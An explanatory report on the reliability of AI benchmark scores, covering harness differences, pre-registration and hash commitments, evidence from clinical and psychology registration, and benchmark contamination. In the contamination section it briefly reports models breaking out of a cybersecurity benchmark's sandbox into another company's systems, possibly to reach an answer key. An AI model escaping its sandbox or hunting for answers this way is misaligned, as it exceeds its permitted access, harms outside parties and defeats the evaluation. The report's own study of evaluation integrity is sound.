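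Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. TNW made the same mistake in its launch coverage. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize gives 98.6% for maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the high-effort run, but readers can't tell. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending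 on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to explain what changed when they revise a published score. If companies had also registered their settings, readers could check that explanation against the original plan.

The gaps on coding tests are smaller but could still reorder a leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own scaffold for this benchmark in February 2026, so a registration needs to state the scaffold's version as well as its name.

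Epoch AI found that scores also vary widely with the company serving the model, especially for openly available models that many companies host. A service relaying requests to one host didn't pass on the correct setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed equally well at all three levels. Other hosts cut answers short or returned errors. When comparing hosts, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For the scores on its public site, it nearly always makes sure that no errors remain. Both policies are defensible, but an evaluator who hadn't chosen one beforehand could pick whichever suited a favoured model.

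Prompts seem to matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different wordings and levels of randomness on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating the test with the same settings produced about as much variation. Recording the prompt is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and prevents someone from trying several wordings and picking the one that happened to score highest.

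### Registering in two stages

Some of these entries, such as the released checkpoint and an outside tester's final prompts, can't exist before tuning begins.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) deals with a similar problem by having researchers register twice. Its template is for predictive modelling, in which researchers train a program to forecast an outcome from data.

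- **Before training,** researchers record their question, the outcome they want to predict, the variables they will use, how they will build the training and test data, how they will filter or transform the data, how they will measure success and which simpler methods they will compare against.
- **Before testing,** they record the finished method and how they trained it, any secondary analyses, any changes to the earlier answers and whether they have ever accessed the test data.

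In the worked example, a researcher wants to predict who survived the Titanic. Before training, the researcher plans to set aside a random 20% of the passengers for the test. Before testing, they register the finished model's settings and report having dropped two variables, sex and age.

Fixing the outcome and the measure of success first is important because these choices can change the conclusion. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could report only the first result.

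Six doctoral students tried the template in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. Several listed options they might try and had to be reminded to commit to one. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, which would have been acceptable only with a rule for which result to report. Another came to prefer a different way of filling in missing survey answers but kept to the registered one. Three of the six said they would go back to the test data if the test result disappointed them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that someone should check the completed form, and that some researchers need to be told why they may use the test data only once.

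For a language model, the first registration would contain the test items, scoring, exclusions, weights and thresholds, along with a rule for choosing the model version. The second would add the version itself and the final prompts. When to register the harness depends on the purpose of the evaluation. In a search for dangerous abilities, it can be left to the second registration, because evaluators need the harness that draws out the model's best performance and may find it only through elicitation. In a comparison of models, it belongs in the first, because Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

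### Proving the date with a hash

Registering the plan publicly on an independent site proves its date. But evaluators may want to keep the plan private until the run is over, particularly if it would reveal secret test items. They can still prove its date by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, which works as a fingerprint.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The procedure is as follows:

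1. The evaluator writes the complete plan in a file.
2. The evaluator's computer generates a long random string, called a salt, and adds it to the file.
3. The computer calculates the hash: *h* = SHA-256(plan + salt).
4. The evaluator publishes *h* somewhere that records the date and that the evaluator can't alter.
5. The evaluator keeps the plan and salt secret and runs the tests.
6. Afterwards the evaluator reveals the plan and salt. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result is *h*.

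The salt stops people from working out the plan by checking guesses against the hash. Suppose a competitor knows the whole plan except for a pass mark between 0.00 and 1.00, to two decimal places. Without a salt, the competitor could hash all 101 possible plans and see which one matches. A random 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

The date comes from step 4, where a time-stamping service can sign the hash together with the current time without seeing the plan. The signature proves that the plan existed by then, but not that the tests came afterwards.

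PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small file format built on this idea. The sample file in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, by PRML's developer, contains a metric, a threshold, a dataset with its own hash, a random seed and the producer's name. Falsify, the accompanying software, puts the file into a standard form before hashing it, because a stray space would otherwise change the hash. Its public registry can add an independent timestamp.

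In Falsify's worked example, the user locks a file that requires an accuracy of at least 0.85. After the run, the user enters an observed accuracy of 0.934 and the program returns a pass. If someone then lowers the threshold in the file to 0.80, the hash no longer matches.

The example also shows the limits of such a small file. The user types in the 0.934, so the check doesn't establish that any run produced it. The sample file also has no entry for the harness or the prompt. With a threshold of 0.85 on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have failed in the Standard harness and passed in the Provider Adapter under the same PRML file. The dataset hash in the sample is evidently a placeholder, since it is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, but it illustrates why a checker needs the dataset as well as its hash.

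Falsify's add-on, *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, fills some of these gaps for users of Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software. It also records the model version and the number of samples, and it checks Inspect's log of the run instead of a number typed in by hand.

PRML is still one person's project. *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* requests funding for outsiders to look for weaknesses. The reviewers would check, among other things, whether someone could open a sealed commitment as two different sets of criteria, which would let an evaluator publish one hash and decide later which plan it stood for.

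The researcher behind the physics study built a similar lock for his plans. Each registration file contains the predictions, the pass criteria, the exact prompts and the scripts for judging answers. He writes the file's SHA-256 hash at the top and marks that version in Git, a system that records changes to files. An automatic check recalculates the hash at every change and blocks the change if the result differs from the recorded hash. If he finds a real flaw after running the experiments, he creates a new version with its own hash, leaves the old one in place and flags the deviation in the results.

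This is a good way to handle amendments, and it prevents accidental or casual edits. But the study's claim that this method makes quiet changes to the criteria impossible is too strong. Someone who controls a Git repository can edit a file, replace the hash, disable the check and rewrite the recorded history, including the dates. Outsiders can rule this out only if someone else held a copy of the file or its hash before the run.

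### Earlier runs and rival plans

An evaluator can cheat in two ways and still publish a valid hash. In the first, the evaluator runs the tests privately, sees a score of 0.87, writes a plan with a threshold of 0.85, publishes the plan's hash and then repeats the run. Every check succeeds because the plan is older than the official result.

In the other, the evaluator registers several plans and reveals only the one that worked. With sealed plans for thresholds of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, a model that scores 0.87 appears to have cleared a bar of 0.85 that somebody set in advance. Nobody sees the failed plan for 0.90. The same trick can turn luck into a finding. If each of 20 independent plans has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

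1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a plan was registered before the model existed, nobody could have run the tests on that model beforehand. This was the case for the researchers who registered their plan for the next language model. For a developer testing a model it already has, a third party could hold the final test items and release them only after the plan is registered. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, that company's logs could also show when somebody first sent the test items to the model. A developer's logs of its own model are weaker evidence because the developer controls them.

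Outside comments on the plan can also help. Carro and colleagues point out that if a reviewer requires even minor changes to a plan, it is harder to pass off a finished study as a planned one. The evaluator's existing results no longer fit the plan, so the evaluator has to rerun the tests under conditions that someone else partly chose.

The easiest remedy is to have researchers answer the question in Hofman and colleagues' template about earlier access to the test data. This relies on honesty, but if researchers deny having had access and it is later discovered, they will have made a false statement rather than just left something out.

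To expose rival plans, a registry would have to record who is registering and for which model. It could then publish the number of sealed plans for each evaluation while keeping their contents secret. It could also set a deadline for the evaluator to open them all, and count any that stay sealed as failures. An evaluator with a good reason to register several plans could name one as the main plan. This requires a single registry, or several that share records, because otherwise an evaluator could register each plan in a different one. Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive and manage registrations.

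### Registering predictions as well as plans

Evaluators can also register the results they expect. Readers can then judge how well the evaluators understood the model, in addition to using the plan to check whether they changed the test.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes a separate test of how well developers can predict their models' behaviour. Users will put a released model into far more situations than any evaluator can try. If a developer can't predict how its model will do on a new set of tests, it probably can't predict how the model will behave in use either.

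Chan imagines a regulator that must approve risky models before release. The developer submits its model and its own test results, and the regulator builds a new set of tests of the same general type but with more varied tasks. The regulator describes each test in detail to the developer, who predicts whether the model will succeed. The regulator then compares these predictions with the model's results. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

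A hash alone would be little use here, because the developer could run the new tests first and register the results as predictions. Chan therefore has the developer make its predictions in a controlled, monitored setting where it can't run the tests. The regulator might also limit the developer's time and computing power, or describe only some of the tests. But if the limits are too strict, nobody could predict the results of even a well-understood model.

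A developer can predict test results accurately without understanding the model. If the model fails 18 of 20 tests, a developer who predicts failure every time scores 90%. Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, which would miss this case. Chan's other suggestion avoids the problem by requiring the developer to beat a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

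Underestimating a dangerous ability is also worse than overestimating it, because the developer may release a model it should have held back. A regulator might therefore punish underestimates more heavily, but developers would then have a reason to predict danger in every case. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction as well, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate their models.

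Chan is unsure whether making these predictions is worth the trouble. Running a wider range of ordinary tests might reassure a regulator more directly, and people may be so bad at predicting results that the scores hardly distinguish one developer from another. Developers can find out with little extra work by recording predictions for the tests they already run.

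## Does fixing a plan in advance work, and what are the objections?

Registering a plan takes time and limits what evaluators can do later, so they need to know whether it makes results more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers have registered studies for longer, but one team has tried it with language models.

### Heart trials before and after registration

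Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result researchers use to judge a treatment. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had registered with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that requires researchers to name their primary outcome beforehand, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

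A heart trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Before registration, researchers could see which outcome had improved and call it the primary one. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to switch, about half of these trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier 57%.

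Luck alone can produce many such benefits. By the usual statistical standard, a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. With 12 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears to help on at least one is about 26%.

But Kaplan and Irvin say that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. Anything besides registration that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. They found evidence against some alternatives. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after), and 23 of the 25 later trials had industry support, which should have made positive results more likely. On the other hand, ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

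### How often researchers depart from their plans

Registration achieves less if researchers ignore what they registered. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the outcomes the researchers had specified before the trial began.

| Outcomes | Specified in advance | Correctly reported | Reported at the wrong level | Not reported |
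|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 97 | 74 | 4 | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 450 | 1 | 367 |

The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared as new, an average of more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke a reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing.

Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that the researchers had declared. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* replied that readers could compare the documents themselves, but the comparison had taken Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. Both journals also said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their trial reports had included dozens of unplanned ones.

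Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to allow changes as long as they are declared. Goldacre and colleagues themselves added two measures that weren't in their original protocol, and declared them.

COMPare measured how often researchers depart from their plans, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show what registration achieves. It also doesn't establish that the changes made treatments look better. Still, nobody could have found the discrepancies without dated plans.

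### Psychology's conflicting results

Some journals go further and review a study's plan before the results exist, promising to publish the paper whatever the researchers find. This format is called a registered report. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers who use it can later make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They found a positive result for the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. They suggest that registered reports may reduce selective publication, false positives or both. But researchers may choose the format for ideas they expect to fail.

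*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found no such gap for ordinary preregistration, in which the journal doesn't promise to publish the study. It paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116.

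This result is weaker evidence against preregistration than it seems, because van den Akker and colleagues counted different kinds of results in the two groups. In the preregistered studies they counted results for the registered hypotheses, while in the others they counted nearly every statistical result that wasn't labelled exploratory. Less important results may be positive less often, which would have lowered the share of positive results in the studies that weren't preregistered and hidden a difference between the groups.

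None of these designs can support a causal claim. In the heart trials, registration applied to everyone after 2000, so the difference can't be put down to careful teams choosing to register, but other changes around that time could explain it. Van den Akker and colleagues matched their studies by year and topic but couldn't rule out that more careful researchers are more likely to preregister. A convincing test would require assigning teams at random to register or not.

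If both psychology results are right, the promise to publish may matter more than the plan. For AI, this suggests that evaluators should commit in advance to publishing the score, as well as to using a particular test.

### Running the plan on the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, is closer to an experiment because the researchers knew the right answers. They wanted to know whether a researcher who manipulates a result on one model would get the same result from the next model released. They used two tasks:

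- **Peer reviews.** The model labels 100 reviews of scientific papers as written by a human or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews is presumably zero.
- **Food diaries.** The model reads 100 pairs of diaries, each from two consecutive days, and picks the day with fewer calories. The second day should win about half the time.

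The 11 configurations differed in wording, worked examples, randomness and the number of items per request. A manipulation succeeded if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, labelled none of the reviews as AI when given them one at a time with a plain prompt, but 13% when given them in batches of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model, labelled none of them as AI in batches either.

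The main measure is the mitigation rate:

Mitigation rate = successful manipulations that fail on the next model ÷ all successful manipulations that have a next model

Across 20 models, the rate was 17 out of 23 for the reviews (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and 32 out of 44 for the diaries (72.7%, 58.2% to 83.7%). It stayed at 60% or above when the imagined cheater registered the configuration that had worked best on the latest model, or the one that had worked best most often so far.

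Most of these figures come from models that already existed when the team registered its plan. In the prospective test, seven manipulations had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first model after it. That is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the same kind of confidence interval for the share that failed would run from about 49% to 97%.

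Thomas and colleagues disclose that their registered plan did not list GPT-5.4 among the earlier models. Including it did not make their result look better. With its predecessor, GPT-5.3, instead, all five successful manipulations would have failed on Grok 4.20.

The fixed thresholds are a bigger problem. A model that picked days by coin toss would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so many of the successful manipulations of the diary task may have been luck. Of all valid results in the published table, 24% reached the 53% threshold. Of those that reached it on one model, 27% reached it again on the next, so an earlier success hardly made another more likely. The protocol did stop these false results from recurring, but the diary figure is weak evidence of whether deliberate manipulation carries over from one model to the next.

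The review task is better evidence on whether manipulations carry over from one model to the next. About 12% of all its valid results reached the threshold, but 26% of the successful manipulations worked again on the next model. Some manipulations evidently carry over, though most don't. But even these cases overlap, since three of the 11 configurations are variants of the same batched prompt.

The protection came from committing to a configuration beforehand; using a newer model would not have been enough. One manipulation carried over to Grok 4.20, and four others that had failed on GPT-5.4 also worked on it. A researcher free to search could have used any of the five.

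The protocol also has to detect real effects. To test this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day more often had fewer calories. The next model detected this about as reliably as a second measurement with the original model did. They haven't shown that any of this extends beyond yes-or-no questions, and each task had only 100 items.

### What six researchers thought of registering

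Hofman and colleagues interviewed the six doctoral students who had tried their template for predictive modelling. Five saw benefits. Four mentioned that it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing the results, and several expected it to make them plan more carefully.

All six also saw obstacles. They mentioned the time it takes, the possible loss of creativity and the difficulty of knowing the best measure in advance. One pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and depart from it without anyone noticing. Another suggested logging each step of data preparation and training, with timestamps, so that others could check.

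Two of the students thought they should be able to keep updating the plan, which would defeat its purpose. The interviews help explain how people misunderstand registration, but with six volunteers and no comparison group, they can't show that registration improves results.

### The main objections

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against preregistration in language technology as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours it, and Socart, who doubts it.

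Socart worries that fixing a plan in advance will stifle exploration. He cites a study of a multilingual language model which found that knowledge learned in one language carried over to others, even those with a different script. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand which patterns would be interesting. Zeny replies that exploratory work doesn't need a registered plan.

There is some evidence that registered work is no less original. The review *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the two groups as equally novel and creative, and the registered reports as more rigorous. This doesn't fully answer Socart's objection, which also includes the fear that if registration brings prestige, researchers will favour safe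 predictions over risky ideas. Evaluators can limit this problem by registering only the final test and searching freely for unexpected behaviour before and after it.

Researchers should also be able to change their minds openly. In one of Socart's examples, Ann and Bob both expect a technique to beat its rivals, but a rival does better on the first three datasets. Ann publishes that finding as if she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Socart thinks Ann's behaviour does less harm, and Zeny would let her relabel her work as exploratory. Relabelling would not make Bob's comparison fair, because he chose his datasets by their results, as a developer does when it picks benchmarks after seeing the scores.

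A more practical problem is that researchers write vague plans or ignore them, as COMPare showed. The best remedy is to have someone else compare the plan with the report. This took Goldacre's team hours for each trial, but software can do part of it for an AI evaluation, for example by checking the model version and threshold.

Socart adds that researchers can look at the data first and register afterwards. Registering before collecting data would prevent this, but few language studies collect new data. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a new model instead of new data.

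Another objection is that the teams that most need the discipline of registration won't register, and those that do will already be careful. Hofman and colleagues concede that this could happen. If it does, voluntary registration would identify careful teams without improving anyone's work. Requiring everyone to register would solve this, but it would burden researchers who have little to hide and whose mistakes do little harm.

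As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose that reviewers could require preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false result could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decision-making. Elsewhere, they argue, mistakes are tolerable because other researchers can quickly correct them. By this standard, evaluators should preregister a test used to clear a model as safe, but perhaps not a routine comparison of chatbots.

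Registration also cannot make a bad test valid. Hofman and colleagues note that a team can register a measure that poorly predicts success in real use, or an unrepresentative dataset. Readers may then trust the test too much because it was registered. Publishing the plan early at least lets outsiders criticise the test before anyone runs it. Socart objects that early feedback would take up more of reviewers' time, and Zeny replies that commenting on an early draft takes much less time than writing a full paper.

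Finally, models change so fast that a plan may soon be out of date. The next-model protocol suggests that this is manageable if the plan sets rules for choosing models instead of naming them. Thomas and colleagues specified which kinds of future model would qualify and excluded any that gave too many unusable answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed that check on the diary task, so they left it out under the existing rule. They calculate that someone registering a plan on a random day during the period they studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model.

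### From hypothesis tests to model scores

Evaluators can rely on the reasoning behind these studies more safely than on the numbers. Someone who can choose among many outcomes can choose a flattering one, whether the outcomes are heart attacks or benchmark scores. But we can't use the fall from 57% to 8% in the heart trials to estimate how much registration would change a leaderboard.

The comparison with hypothesis testing is imperfect, partly because a hypothesis test gives a yes-or-no answer, while a benchmark score is an estimate. A score of 72% can be too high or too low, but it isn't a false positive. The comparison works better when evaluators use scores to pick a winner or apply a threshold, because a late choice can then reverse the result.

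The incentives may also be reversed for AI developers. Researchers testing heart drugs usually hope for positive results, and they got fewer of them after registration. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing. If registration works the same way for these tests, it should lead to more warnings, but none of these studies looked at such a case.

Socart also argues that one good experiment can show that a technique sometimes helps, but showing that it never helps would mean trying it in every setting. Likewise, a repeatable demonstration can show that a model has a dangerous ability, even if nobody planned the test. Failed attempts can't prove that the ability is absent, and they are even weaker evidence if the evaluators chose which attempts to report. Registration therefore matters more for claims that a model is safe than for claims that it is dangerous.

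The obvious deadline for registering a clinical trial is the start of the first patient's treatment. Søgaard and colleagues see no such deadline in language research, where a researcher can run an experiment in private before registering it. They also consider registration less urgent in their field, partly because experiments that need few resources are easy for others to repeat. That reason applies only when the benchmark is public and the model has been released. With an unreleased checkpoint or a secret set of questions, outsiders depend much more on the evaluator's record.

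The next-model protocol also needs adapting. Thomas and colleagues used language models as measuring instruments, so they could swap one for another, but an evaluator who wants to know what a particular model can do can't find out by testing its successor. A benchmark owner could still fix the tests and harness now and apply them to whatever model comes next. This would restrict the owner's choices, but a developer who has seen the questions could still train the model to answer them, a problem that clinical trials of heart patients don't have.

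## Should developers be able to see the tests?

If evaluators publish the tests they have fixed in advance, anyone can look for mistakes, dispute the scoring or repeat the run. But developers can then train on the tests, deliberately or by accident, so a high score may show only that a model has memorized the answers. Secret tests are harder to train on, but outsiders have to trust that the questions and answers are sound.

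### How the answers reach a model

Most simply, a model can copy test answers from its training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where public benchmarks often appear with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for such copying in four base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the item's full question and reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

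ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, made by the Chinese company Baidu, did this for 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and even reproduced a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1%.

Scoring rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that are part of the hidden scoring but not in the instructions. A model could partly guess these from textbooks on harmony. But an automated judge found possible leaks of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks when Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

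Paraphrases are harder to catch, because developers mostly filter their training data by looking for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Many of them probably weren't copied from the tests. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers often write for other reasons.

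Developers also train models on synthetic data (text written by other models). If one of those other models has seen a benchmark, its text may contain close copies of the items or the reasoning behind the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspect that something similar happened to the model Math-Shepherd. It did much better on a well-known arithmetic benchmark than on new questions, but showed little sign of having memorised the benchmark.

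Even running a test can expose it to the developer. If a model is available only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them to train the next model.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out several routes that remain open even if nobody outside ever sees the items:

- **Source material.** A private medical test may draw on published case reports that are in the training data.
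- **Later events.** A question may ask for a forecast of something that had already happened when the model was trained.
- **Known formats.** A model may have practised so many similar questions that it recognises the pattern and skips the reasoning.
- **Lookup during the test.** A model with tools may find the answers on the web or in files left in the test environment.

In an extreme case in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their sandbox and into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether they got an answer key by doing so.

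Freezing the tests alone closes none of these routes, because it fixes which tests count but not what a model has seen. Freezing a public set of tests early even gives developers more time to adapt to it. An evaluator can close some routes by keeping the test items secret, or by writing them only after the developer has finished the model.

| Route | Does keeping the items secret stop it? | Does finishing the model before writing the items stop it? |
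|---|---|---|
| Copies on the web | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrases of the items | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data based on the items | Yes | Yes |
| Items sent to the developer's servers | No | Yes, but not for its next model |
| Source material | No | No |
| Later events | No | Only if the answer was still unknown |
| Practice on a known format | No | No |
| Lookup during the test | Only if the answers are out of the model's reach | No |

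Evaluators rarely report on every type of contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents, including evaluation papers and material released by developers, and none of the documents addressed every type. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the detailed percentages are not very reliable.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write new questions as hard as the published ones and test the model on both:

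Contamination gap = score on published items − score on fresh items of equal difficulty

Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write 2,108 new problems without help from AI. They removed any that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality check, and removed others so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. The remaining 1,205 became GSM1k.

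The researchers took unusual care to make the new problems as difficult as the old ones in GSM8k. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that couldn't have trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did as much as 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models showed a gap. The leading models of mid-2024 showed almost none. Zhang and colleagues think that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them, so a leaked test doesn't always inflate the score. A gap can also have causes other than leaked problems, such as a developer picking the checkpoint that scored best on GSM8k.

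More recent comparisons give mixed results. *GIM* (2026) has 615 public and 205 private items of similar difficulty. None of the 47 model configurations tested had the systematic advantage on the public items that contamination would produce. This suggests the two sets are well matched, but some of the models may have finished training before the public items appeared, so the comparison will be more informative in a year or two.

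*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found large score drops when it repeated an earlier test called MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly. Six older models lost 7.0 points on average, and 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

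The changed questions may be harder, though, in which case even a model that had never seen the originals would do worse. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests controlling for this by comparing sets of questions with the same mix of difficulty. The evaluator estimates each question's difficulty from the share of reference models that get it right, using models that predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data.

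The evaluator also needs to fix the rewording method in advance, as Angulo and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can pick the method that causes the biggest drop in scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a more serious problem with measuring gaps. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or paraphrases of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them would have suggested no contamination. Accuracy didn't rise on a related benchmark, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that one, so this is weak evidence that the model had learned nothing more general.

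In a more realistic experiment, only 4 in every 10,000 training examples were paraphrases, and scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. A private test set written in the same way as a public one may therefore fail to reveal much of the score inflation. Evaluators can reduce this risk by also testing the same skill in a different format.

Instead of writing new questions, evaluators can give no credit for items that a model can recite. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this with an "Anti-Hack score". ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a fair measure of its programming ability, since it had also solved the few problems it didn't recite. The adjustment unfairly removes credit for recited items that the model could have solved anyway,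 and it misses leaked items that the model didn't happen to recite.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows the benefits and drawbacks of publishing a test. Its tasks come from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model gets the unfixed code and a description of the fault, and its repair counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 earlier tasks and keeping 500.

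By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to flaws in the models or in the benchmark. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked any problem they reported.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks:

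- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One would accept only code containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If a model without inside knowledge fails all of them, it can score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A higher score would therefore have been suspicious.

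OpenAI had already become suspicious of one of its own models, GPT-5.2, because it had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of these, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes, that the setting had appeared around version 4.1.

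To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could see the answers and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. A second model graded how much each reply revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

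This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, or how much this raised each model's score. The 59.4% figure also can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. Selecting tasks this way would catch tests that reject good repairs but not tests that accept bad ones.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI itself competes on such benchmarks, but anyone can check its examples because the tasks are public.

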